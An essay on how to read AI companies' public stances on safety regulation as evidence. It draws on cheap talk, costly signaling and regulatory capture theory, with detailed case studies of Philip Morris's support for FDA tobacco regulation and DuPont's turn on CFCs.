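# Reading AI companies' public positions on safety regulation as evidence

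## What a company's stated position can and cannot tell an observer

AI companies take part in making the rules that govern AI. Their executives testify before legislatures and sign open letters, their lobbyists support or oppose bills, and some companies fund election campaigns. Legislators, journalists and investors treat what a company says publicly about a rule, its *stated position*, as evidence of how the company will behave. Outsiders have had to interpret such statements before, when tobacco, chemical and oil companies endorsed regulation of their own products. A company's *private position*, what it asks of lawmakers out of public view, does not always match its stated one.

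Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) endorses a state bill that would require every such developer to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and pay an outside evaluator to audit its models and safety practices. One observer might conclude that the company is sincere, because its founders have warned about these dangers for years and now support a law that would bind their own company. Another might conclude that it is acting out of self-interest, because it already writes safety plans and pays auditors, so the bill would add little to its costs, while a competitor that does neither would have to hire staff to comply. Both observers have their facts right, and the endorsement is consistent with either explanation.

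People disagree about a company's support for a safety bill partly because they treat three separate questions as one. Whether AI is as dangerous as the company says is a scientific question. Whether the bill is good is a policy question, and its supporters' motives don't settle it. The third question is whether the company will follow the spirit of the law, keep supporting it once it restricts the company's business, or lobby to weaken it a year later. A company can be right about the danger and endorse a sound bill, yet abandon it after a quarter of poor results. A legislator deciding how far to rely on the company's word therefore needs to predict what the company will do.

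### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, gives such a forecast its structure. Call a company *sincere* if it would stand by its position once that became expensive, and *insincere* if it would not. In odds form the rule reads:

odds of sincerity after the statement = odds of sincerity before it × [ P(statement, if sincere) ÷ P(statement, if insincere) ]

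The bracketed term is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the statement is if the company is sincere than if it is insincere. When sincere and insincere companies are equally likely to issue an endorsement, the ratio is one, and the observer should not treat the endorsement as evidence of either sincerity or bad faith.

An observer can learn more from a company's refusal to sign an undemanding pledge than from its signature. If nearly every sincere company would sign, and most insincere ones would too, a signature is only weak evidence of sincerity, but a refusal is stronger evidence of insincerity because sincere companies would hardly ever refuse.

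A company's support for a rule can be both self-interested and sincere in this sense. A company that profits from a rule has good reason to keep supporting it while the profit lasts. An observer who attributes the support to self-interest may therefore be right about the motive and still expect the company to comply. Knowing the motive helps the observer predict when the company's position might change, such as after a shift in its market position or the arrival of a new competitor.

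### Cheap talk

Most of what companies say about regulation is *cheap talk*, meaning statements the speaker can make and abandon without penalty. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) uses a slightly stricter definition, communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm, Rayco, that has a demanding job suited to an able worker and an easy job suited to a less able one. Only the applicant, Sally, knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco can believe her because a lie would hurt her too.

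If the demanding job instead pays better and poor performance goes unnoticed, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so an observer learns nothing from her claim. In Bayes' rule, this means the likelihood ratio has fallen to one.

Companies and legislators usually stand somewhere between these cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation. A better-informed sender reports a single number, and the receiver's response affects them both. In Farrell and Rabin's retelling, the true number is *t* and the sender would like the receiver to believe *t + b*, where both sides know the bias *b*. The receiver can't solve the problem by subtracting an amount *c* from every claim, because the sender will add *c* to the next one. But vague reports can still be informative. Suppose the receiver will only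 ever believe one of a few broad bands, such as "low", "middling" or "high". A sender whose true figure is low might like to exaggerate a little, but the only way to exaggerate is to say "middling", which may be further than the sender wants to go. So the sender reports the right band, and the receiver learns only the band. As the bias grows, the bands get wider, until a single band covers everything and the receiver learns nothing from the report.

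In a cheap talk model, if strict rules would suit a developer somewhat more than they suit the public, a legislator can still learn from the developer that the danger it sees in its own models is serious rather than slight, but should not expect an honest figure. The entry on *Cheap Talk* in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* lists ways for a listener to deal with a biased expert: talk for longer, consult more experts, or write a contract. In AI policy, the easiest of these is to hear from several companies, which helps most when their interests conflict.

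An awkward result in this literature is that ignoring all talk is always consistent with rationality. A speaker who expects to be ignored has no reason to say anything informative, so listeners are right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin thought this absurd as a description of people who share a language. Real listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They added that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. It is doubtful how far this applies to a corporate policy letter, which several departments have edited before anyone signs it.

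### Costly signals

A company's actions may show whether it is sincere when its statements do not. A *costly signal* is an action that would be too expensive for a company that did not mean what it said. The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which uses arithmetic to show that expense alone does not make an action informative.

Spence imagined two groups of workers, one producing 1 unit of value and the other 2. An employer cannot tell them apart but can see their education, which in the example makes nobody better at the job. Education level *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least education level *y\** and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get that much education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, which means *y\** must exceed 1. More productive workers will get it if 2 − *y\**/2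 is greater than 1, which means *y\** must be below 2. Education therefore sorts the workers perfectly when *y\** is between 1 and 2. Both groups reach *y\** if it is below 1, and neither does if it is above 2.

An action helps an observer judge a company's intentions when it burdens a company without those intentions more than one that has them. A company that intends to test its models anyway loses little by contracting with an outside evaluator, whereas one that would rather ship untested models loses months. A large donation to safety research is weaker evidence because a rich company can afford it whatever it intends, so the donation may distinguish companies by wealth instead. Spence made the same point about jobs. An attribute can be a useful signal for one sort of work and useless for another, because how hard it is to acquire may depend on the ability needed for the first and not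 on the ability needed for the second.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They sorted costly signals into four kinds, following a scheme by the political scientist Kai Quek. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, had noticed that a cost can fall now or later, and that it can depend on what the sender does next or not, which makes four combinations:

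- *Tying hands.* The sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word. CSET's examples include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models.
- *Sunk costs.* The sender pays now and cannot get the money back. Large investments in testing facilities belong here, and CSET adds licensing and registration requirements for algorithms.
- *Installment costs.* The sender commits to pay over time whatever happens. An example is continuing verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centers.
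- *Reducible costs.* The sender pays now but can earn the cost back by following through. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. The outlay makes sense for a developer that goes on to use them.

Quek also tested how persuasive each kind is. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which one country threatens another with war over territory, and varied the cost of the threat between 0, 2 and 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a threat with a cost of 2 was no more believable than one with a cost of 0, and credibility rose only at 10. For reducible costs, credibility rose at each step. The experiment measured what onlookers believed about an imaginary country, not whether anyone carried out a threat, so it is better evidence of how people perceive signals than of what signals predict.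 Still, it suggests that small sacrifices do little to make a company more believable.

Two episodes from 2026 show how the test works on real conduct. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7 the developer Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a technical account of a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model's cybersecurity skills too advanced for broad release and gave access only to selected partners. A company indifferent to the risk would be less likely to forgo general sales, so the likelihood ratio is above one. It is harder to say how far above, because the system card also publicized that Anthropic had an exceptionally powerful model, and an indifferent company might have valued that publicity.

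Then in June the US government barred non-US nationals from two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later, and that the government lifted its restrictions within three weeks. Losing every customer for a product is expensive, but the suspension is poor evidence of anyone's intentions because even a careless company would have had to respond to the legal order.

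A signal that is reliable when it is sent can become unreliable later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, studied how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI against them, and they named two difficulties that also apply to companies. In a *power shift*, the sender becomes so strong that a penalty that once looked large no longer deters it. In a *type shift*, the sender's aims change, because new people take charge or because the same people come to want something else. A laboratory that makes a safety pledge when it has few customers might undergo both shifts within a few years, once it has large revenues to protect and new investors on its board. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) observes that everyone would like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of carrying it out. It recommends looking beyond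 promises to the "natural" signals that organizations give off in ordinary business, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* likewise warns that not all signals are intentional.

### Why a firm may want regulation

CSET counts a licensing requirement as a cost to the company that supports it, but an economist of regulation may see it as a benefit to companies that already have a license.

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the classic statement of the view that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, control over the entry of rivals, restraints on substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is the least attractive because new firms will enter to share it, which was his explanation for why American oil refiners preferred import quotas to a subsidy.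 Control over entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound payload if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

Later writers called this *regulatory capture*, meaning that regulation is bent to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. AI companies that ask for rules are now often accused of it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the phrase appears nowhere in Stigler's article. They also list its weaknesses. Stigler overstated the power of business, which often fights costly rules and loses. Within a decade, the federal government was dismantling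 the airline and trucking controls that his theory treated as benefits to those industries. His statistics also have another possible explanation. He found heavier trucks in states with long rail hauls and attributed this to the railroads' influence, but those states may just have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger.

Their most useful objection here is that Stigler assumed private and public interests conflict without showing that they do, when a rule can serve both. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is worthwhile, and large established firms can bear the expense far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and they also drove many small banks out of the market.

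Many of these stories involve *raising rivals' costs*, or gaining from a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't need to take losses or have large reserves, and it gains even if the rivals survive, because higher costs make them weaker competitors. The paper's example, which is close to the AI case, is a mandatory product standard that may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

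A company can profit from a rule even if the rule raises its own costs. In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) showed that, if a firm's output stays fixed, a rule raises its profit whenever it raises the price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. The price depends on the costs of producers who can only just afford to stay in business, so a rule that raises their costs the most can increase the profit of a firm whose costs also rise. A company's claim that a law will cost it money therefore doesn't prove that the law would reduce its profit. The model assumes competitors too small to influence the price, which is only loosely true of the few frontier AI developers.

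The same analysis can also count in a company's favor. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs, an observer can reject that explanation for the company's support, though this alone doesn't prove that the company's motive is public-spirited. In the bill imagined above, an exemption for small developers would weaken the charge that the endorser wants to crush startups, but the endorser might still want to burden the one or two large rivals that have no auditors yet. Salop and colleagues acknowledged in 1984 that there was little decisive evidence that rent seeking, the pursuit of profit through government favors, was the sole explanation for laws of this kind.

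Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* illustrates how groups with different motives can support the same regulation. Laws in parts of the United States banned liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because they closed legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had money to offer them. An AI company may have both kinds of supporters on its staff: researchers who fear the technology and executives who see an advantage in the rule. Its endorsement is then honest from some of them and tactical from others. The endorsement doesn't show which group would prevail once the rule became a burden, because it was written while both groups agreed.

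A company may also support a rule to avoid a worse one. If it expects a strict law, backing a mild one is a way to end up with less regulation. In the United States, the mild law may be a federal one that preempts, or displaces, state laws on the same subject. The endorsement then shows that the company prefers the mild rule to the strict one, but not whether it prefers the mild rule to none. To interpret the endorsement, an observer has to consider what the company thought would happen otherwise. Timing also matters, because support that appears only after a tougher bill starts to move through a legislature is easier to explain as an attempt to avoid that bill than earlier support is.

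### Where positions appear, and what a false one costs

Where a company states its position affects how much it risks by misstating it. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, built a model on the observation that people communicate through several channels at once and that misreporting carries a penalty in some of them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that theorists had tended to study two extremes, talk in which anyone may lie freely and disclosure in which speakers can stay silent but cannot lie. Company statements fall all along the range between these extremes.

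| Channel | What outsiders learn | What misstatement costs in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches, interviews, essays | The stated position, in general terms | Reputation |
| Open letters and voluntary commitments (public promises about safety that no law enforces) | Who signed, and the promise | Reputation, and possible action by the Federal Trade Commission if a promise deceives consumers |
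| Testimony to a legislature | Answers under questioning | Up to five years in prison for knowingly lying to Congress about a material fact |
| Letters on bills, registered support or opposition | The company's side on a specific text, often with the amendments it wants | Mostly the trust of lawmakers |
| Federal lobbying reports | Spending and the bills at issue, but not which side the company took | Civil fines of up to $200,000, and prison for corrupt violations |
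| Trade associations, which lobby for many member companies | The association's position, often without members' names | Very little for any one member |
| Super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates | Donors and amounts | The donation itself, plus penalties for false reports |
| Securities filings | Facts and risks that matter to investors | Investor lawsuits, regulatory penalties, and prison for willful fraud |
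| Private requests to lawmakers | Nothing, unless someone leaks or later testifies | Embarrassment on exposure |

Penalties for lying also vary within a channel. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) contrast the 8-K, a report that a listed company files after a major event, with management's earnings forecasts. Readers can check much of an 8-K, so lying in one is very risky. A legal "safe harbor" protects many honest forecasts that turn out wrong, and lying in a forecast is less risky.

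Nearly all of these penalties apply to false statements of fact. A policy position is a preference, which the law lets anyone change. If an executive tells a Senate committee under oath that the company favors licensing, and its lobbyists oppose a licensing bill two years later, the executive has probably committed no offense. Sworn testimony therefore predicts what the company will support about as poorly as a statement on a podcast does, though it is much better evidence of how many incidents the company has had.

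Securities filings have a similar limit. Lawyers list regulation as a risk in almost every filing, so a company that praises a bill in public is about as likely to list that kind of law as a risk whether or not its praise is sincere. A specific figure for what the law would cost the company is stronger evidence.

The amendments a company requests are often the most informative evidence of its position, because they show what it wants in exchange for its support. A company may endorse a bill "if amended" and then propose removing the audit requirement. When it makes the request privately to a legislator's staff, it has more reason to ask for what it wants and less reason to make the request look good to the public, but outsiders may not see the request for years.

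## Philip Morris and the regulation of tobacco

Outsiders can now read much of what Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company and the maker of Marlboro, asked of lawmakers in private. In 1998 the company and three other large manufacturers settled lawsuits with 46 US states, which led to the release of their internal documents. Those documents cover the years in which Philip Morris stopped fighting regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and began to lobby for it. In 2009 Congress passed a law that the company supported, so an observer can compare its public position with its private one and with the outcome.

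### From lawsuit to support

For years the FDA, which regulates food, drugs and medical devices, turned down health groups' petitions to regulate cigarettes. In August 1996 it claimed authority over cigarettes, reasoning that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device that delivers it. Its rules would have restricted advertising that reached children and put the words "Nicotine-Delivery Device" on every pack. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled in their favor, holding that Congress had never given the FDA this power.

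Soon after winning its lawsuit against the FDA, Philip Morris began telling the public that it wanted federal regulation. McDaniel and Malone, in *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), traced the change through about 3,000 company documents and found that executives had begun discussing a new policy privately in October 1998, more than a year before the lawsuit ended. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* describes a 1999 internal presentation that called it desirable to work with regulators on open scientific questions, such as how to measure a reduction in harm.

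Philip Morris denied that it had reversed itself. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), a briefing for legislators, sets out the company's argument. The law that the FDA invoked in 1996 allows drugs and devices onto the market only if they are safe and effective. Nobody can show that cigarettes are, so the FDA would have had to ban them, and the company wanted a new law that regulated cigarettes separately from drugs and devices. The Supreme Court agreed that the existing law would have required a ban, so the argument was more than an excuse. But the law that Philip Morris eventually backed also ordered the FDA to reissue the 1996 rule without its nicotine label, so the company ended up supporting most of the restrictions it had sued to stop.

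Litigation had given Philip Morris reasons to reconsider. Through the 1980s manufacturers denied that nicotine was addictive, because they could hardly tell a jury that an addicted smoker had chosen freely. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* recounts that Philip Morris conceded to a Senate committee in October 1997 that smoking is addictive "under some definitions". That year the large manufacturers also agreed to a deal with state attorneys general that would have given the FDA limited authority over tobacco, but Congress never approved it. According to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*, that deal was worth $368 billion, and the smaller 1998 settlement left out FDA regulation. The 1998 settlement still cost the industry $206 billion over 25 years. In Philip Morris's own polls from 1997 and 1998, between 45% and 49% of Americans viewed the company unfavorably.

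### Public and private reasons

In June 2000 the company said that the industry would benefit from the predictability of knowing the rules. Before saying much more, it commissioned 12 focus groups to find out which explanations for its new position people would believe. McDaniel and Malone report that participants found business motives, including a stable environment, fewer lawsuits, good publicity and milder rules, more plausible than moral ones. After a national poll in March 2001 gave similar results, an internal memo listed "stability, predictability and uniformity" as core messages, along with the claim that regulation would help ensure that only informed adults chose to smoke.

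So when Philip Morris admitted to some self-interest, it was using a message it had tested. The admission isn't necessarily a sign of candor, because a company trying to persuade the public had good reason to make it whether or not the interest it admitted to was its main motive. The stated reason may still have been true. Manufacturers do value predictable rules, and some of what the company told the public matches what its executives told each other. Publicly and privately, they argued that regulation was coming anyway and that a law passed soon would be milder than one passed later. They expected the Republican Congress of 2001 to be more accommodating than any future Democratic one.

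Executives were more open in private about the company's image. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, told the board that regulation was part of a larger plan, called Societal Alignment, to end Philip Morris's isolation and make the public see it as a normal, legitimate corporation. A poor reputation hurt the company's stock price, political influence and employee morale. Polling that month suggested that support for the FDA could help a good deal, since the share of adults with an unfavorable view of the company fell from 50% to 35% once they learned of this support.

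Supporting regulation also promised protection from lawsuits. On the advocacy site PR Watch, Anne Landman describes a 1998 memo in which the company lawyer Mark Berlind recommended supporting regulation to preserve the principle that adults may "assume" the risks of smoking. In American injury law, a defendant can sometimes avoid paying damages by showing that the plaintiff knew of a danger and accepted it. A better reputation might also help the company with juries. When the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering in 1999, Philip Morris argued in its defense that its support for FDA regulation proved it had changed.

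McDaniel and Malone concluded that the effort to repair the company's image was the main explanation. Their evidence is strong for 2000 and 2001, when most of the relevant documents were written. It is much weaker for later years, because the archive at the time held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004. Both researchers worked in tobacco control, with funding from the National Cancer Institute and an anti-smoking foundation. This may have influenced which documents they selected, though the quotations come from the company's staff.

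### What the company asked for in private

Philip Morris published a white paper in March 2001 that described the kind of regulation it favored. The paper omitted one of the company's main conditions for supporting FDA regulation, which was that Congress keep the preemption clause of a 1965 federal law. The clause overrides state rules on cigarette warnings, and courts had read it as blocking some claims for damages as well. When a Senate bill threatened to repeal the clause, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told the senator's staff that "we would do everything in our power to kill this bill".

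The company also hid how closely it worked with sympathetic legislators. In June 2001 Parrish told the *Washington Post* that Philip Morris had "significant problems" with a bill by Representative Tom Davis and did not back it. Meanwhile, the company's public relations firm appears to have drafted talking points, an opinion article and a letter seeking co-sponsors for Davis to use. Two months later Berlind admitted to a trade publication that the company preferred the Davis bill and a similar one by Senator Bill Frist. He told the public relations firm that he had only conceded the obvious, and an executive there replied that he "would still not concede the obvious". The company's public position understated its support here, because lawmakers would have found it harder to vote for a bill known to be Philip Morris's own.

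Neither bill passed. In 2004 the company endorsed a stricter one that the main health groups also backed. The US Congress passed a later version as the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009). The table compares what Philip Morris wanted in 2001 with what it got.

| Issue | Philip Morris in 2001 | The 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to cigarettes | None that significantly alter taste or remove nicotine | Any change that protects public health, short of a total ban or zero nicotine |
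| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Text and color pictures, on half of the front and back |
| "Light" and similar terms | Allowed | Banned unless the FDA approves the claim |
| Products sold as less risky | Judged by their benefit to individual smokers | Judged by their effect on the whole population, including nonsmokers |
| Advertising seen mainly by adults | No new limits | Limits as far as the First Amendment allows |
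| 1965 preemption clause | Kept | Kept, but states may limit the time, place and manner of advertising |

The company kept its most important protections. The FDA could not ban cigarettes or require manufacturers to remove all the nicotine. On most other points, Philip Morris accepted terms that it had earlier resisted. McDaniel and Malone suspected in 2005 that its endorsement of the stricter bill was for show, since it probably knew that the bill would die in Congress that year. That suspicion was reasonable then, but the company went on supporting the bill when it had a good chance of passing. The Act became law in June 2009 after votes of 79 to 17 in the Senate and 307 to 97 in the House. Still, Philip Morris might have accepted these terms without liking them if it expected something worse from a Democratic Congress.

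### Why smaller rivals objected

Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States. Its two main rivals, R.J. Reynolds (the maker of Camel) and Lorillard (the maker of Newport), together sold about 38%. Both opposed the bill, though they said they supported FDA regulation in principle. Reuters' *Cigarette makers divided as US tobacco wars resume* (2007) reports that some called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". A Reynolds spokesman said it "restricts our ability to compete", and one analyst said the company did not want to be stuck at 10% of the market with Camel.

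The objection describes a case of raising rivals' costs, as the limits on advertising illustrate. Smokers who see no advertisements tend to keep buying a familiar brand, and Marlboro was the most familiar. The Washington Examiner's critical column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* (2009) points out that Marlboro alone outsold all Reynolds and Lorillard brands combined in 2008. Limits on advertising make it harder for challengers to take the leader's customers, and they save the leader money on its own advertising.

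The Act's rules for new products had a similar effect. Any cigarette on general sale in the United States on February 15, 2007 could stay on the market without review. A manufacturer that wanted to sell a newer one had two main routes. It could show that the product was "substantially equivalent" to one on sale at that date, meaning that it had the same characteristics or that any differences raised no new questions of public health. Otherwise it had to persuade the FDA that selling the product would be appropriate for protecting public health, taking into account people who might start smoking or fail to quit. The Congressional Research Service found it hard to imagine an ordinary cigarette passing that test. Philip Morris faced the same requirements whenever it wanted to change Marlboro, but a company with half the market has less need of new products than one trying to catch up.

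Inspections, testing and record-keeping also cost money, and analysts told Reuters that Philip Morris could absorb such costs more easily than smaller firms. They also thought the company was well ahead in developing a less harmful cigarette. The Act gave it a legal way to advertise such a product. Parrish replied that the bill could lead companies to compete on reducing the harm from tobacco and would bring clearer standards.

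Some provisions of the Act helped Philip Morris's competitors. It gave small manufacturers at least four extra years to meet manufacturing standards. It also banned fruit, clove and other flavors in cigarettes but exempted menthol cigarettes, which made up more than a quarter of the market. Many people saw the menthol exemption as a concession to win Philip Morris's support, but it also protected Lorillard, whose Newport was the best-selling menthol brand.

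The rivals' opposition was useful to Philip Morris. One of its lawyers told a congressman that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because the effort would then not look pro-tobacco. When an industry is divided over a rule, the company that supports it can look more public-spirited than it is, but the division shows only that the rule would affect the companies differently, or that they expected it to.

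### The case for the law

Health groups knew that Philip Morris wanted the law, and many supported it anyway. Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, and cigarettes were exempt from ordinary consumer protections such as ingredient disclosure and product testing. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association had opposed the Davis bill in 2001 because they said it would let manufacturers resist any change by claiming that smokers would find the new cigarettes unpalatable. They endorsed the later bill, which had no such clause. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, concluded in 2007 that large and lasting reductions in tobacco use would require stronger federal regulation.

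Some health researchers thought these groups had conceded too much. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, published in 2009, argues that the Act prevents states from setting their own product standards. States had used that power to require cigarettes that are less likely to start fires while the industry blocked federal action. The FDA also has to consider whether a new standard is technically achievable and whether it would create a black market, and each requirement gives manufacturers grounds to sue. Ruth Malone worried that FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, and 63% of respondents in the company's own poll agreed that it would. She told UCSF (2005), her university, that caution was warranted with any FDA bill "palatable to the world's largest tobacco company".

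Malone's advice is a sensible reason to read such a bill closely, but a weaker reason to reject it. The health groups were able to block the company's preferred bills in 2001 and hold out for better terms because they argued about the text rather than the company's motives.

### After 2009

The rivals' prediction that the law would freeze the market has been fairly accurate. Philip Morris had 49.8% of retail sales in 2004, according to company figures reproduced by Tompkins County in New York, and 50.4% in the last quarter of 2008. Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris USA*, a profile that covers events as late as 2019, still puts the company's share at almost 50%. The Act may not be the reason, because that share was already steady before the Act passed. Market share also doesn't measure everything rivals feared, since a company that faces weaker competition can charge more while keeping the same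 share.

Philip Morris mostly left the early lawsuits against the Act to others. Reynolds, Lorillard and two smaller companies sued in August 2011 over the FDA's new picture warnings, and a federal appeals court struck the pictures down. Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, stayed out of the case, although Philip Morris had complained in 2001 that picture warnings "humiliate adults for legal choices they make". This is weak evidence that the company was consistent in accepting the Act, since a victory for Reynolds would also free Marlboro from the pictures, at no cost to Altria. In 2015 Philip Morris, which still contested how far the law reached, joined its rivals in suing the FDA over guidance that would have required the agency to review changes to labels and pack sizes. The court ruled for the companies on labels and for the FDA on pack sizes.

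Shops largely followed the new rules. Rose, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *Retailer Adherence to Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act*, inspected 324 retailers in North Carolina in 2011 and found that 84.3% complied with all 12 provisions they checked. The Act's effect on health is harder to establish. About a fifth of American adults smoked in 2009, and *Harmful Marketing* puts the figure at 13.7% for 2018, down from 42% in 1965. These totals don't isolate the Act's contribution, because the decline began long before the Act and other causes were at work after it. *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model* reports that the inflation-adjusted price of a pack rose from $5.60 in 2012 to $6.60 in 2019, and that strict workplace smoking bans covered about three quarters of the country by 2019.

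### Support for regulation and concern for health

Philip Morris's support for FDA regulation was real. The company backed an FDA law for more than eight years before the Act passed, even after losing several of its original conditions, so its position in 2001 was an accurate guide to its position in 2009. Altria also spent $83 million on lobbying from 2003 to 2009, more than the rest of the industry combined, although that total includes lobbying on other issues.

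Someone who also expected Philip Morris to market cigarettes more responsibly would have been less accurate. In August 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in the racketeering case against Philip Morris and other manufacturers. She found that the major companies were still marketing to young people, and that after the 1998 settlement they had sharply increased promotional spending in ways that encouraged young people to start smoking. By then, Philip Morris had been saying publicly for six years that it wanted regulation, partly to keep cigarettes away from minors. Congress included Kessler's findings in the opening of the Act.

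In its defense, the company could point to the youth smoking prevention department it created in 1998 and to its programs to help smokers quit. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* (McDaniel, Lown and Malone, 2017) studied the internal records of those programs and found that concern about regulation had motivated the work with young smokers. The company also told the public that FDA regulation would give smokers more information about ingredients, but *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how it had worked through trade associations and other businesses to oppose a Massachusetts rule that required such disclosure.

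Philip Morris might well have supported the 2009 Act whether it cared about its customers' health or only about its reputation, its lawsuits and its lead over Camel. As evidence of concern about health, its support therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one, regardless of how long it lasted or how much the company spent on it.

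## DuPont and the phase-out of CFCs

Philip Morris supported regulation of a product that it intended to keep selling. The chemical company DuPont went further in the 1980s, backing international limits on CFCs, one of its most successful products, and then announcing that it would stop making them.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn and have low toxicity, so they made good coolants for refrigerators and air conditioners. Manufacturers also used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic circuit boards. DuPont sold them under the name Freon. In the mid-1970s the company had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history to which DuPont officials contributed.

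### From resistance to a phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine catalyzes the breakdown of ozone, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

DuPont and other producers put $3 million to $5 million into academic research, and DuPont urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Its officials pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". The pledge did not bind DuPont, because the company would decide for itself which research was credible.

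In 1975 one of DuPont's customers, Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, stopped using CFC propellants. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In March 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other federal agencies banned CFC propellants in spray cans, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). American producers then had too much capacity, and for more than a decade their prices rose no faster than inflation. European producers kept their aerosol customers because their governments rejected the American approach.

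In 1980 the EPA proposed to limit other uses of CFCs and eventually to ban them. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The pressure soon faded, as the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4% and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. It had spent about $70 million on that work in the late 1970s, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that substitutes were too expensive to compete.

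British scientists announced in 1985 that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. In June 1986, DuPont scientists Joe Steed and Mac McFarland began reviewing the evidence. CFC use was growing again, and they found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. Steed also expected strict US regulation unless the industry acted first. He had good reason, because the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to follow up its 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, a settlement required the agency to reach a decision on domestic production by 1986.

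In September 1986 DuPont called for a treaty to limit worldwide CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate hazard at current levels, and noted that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. But scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth, so the company now thought a limit prudent. It said it could sell substitutes in volume within about five years if the market or regulators provided the incentive. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s. DuPont supported the treaty, though it maintained that the science justified only a cap.

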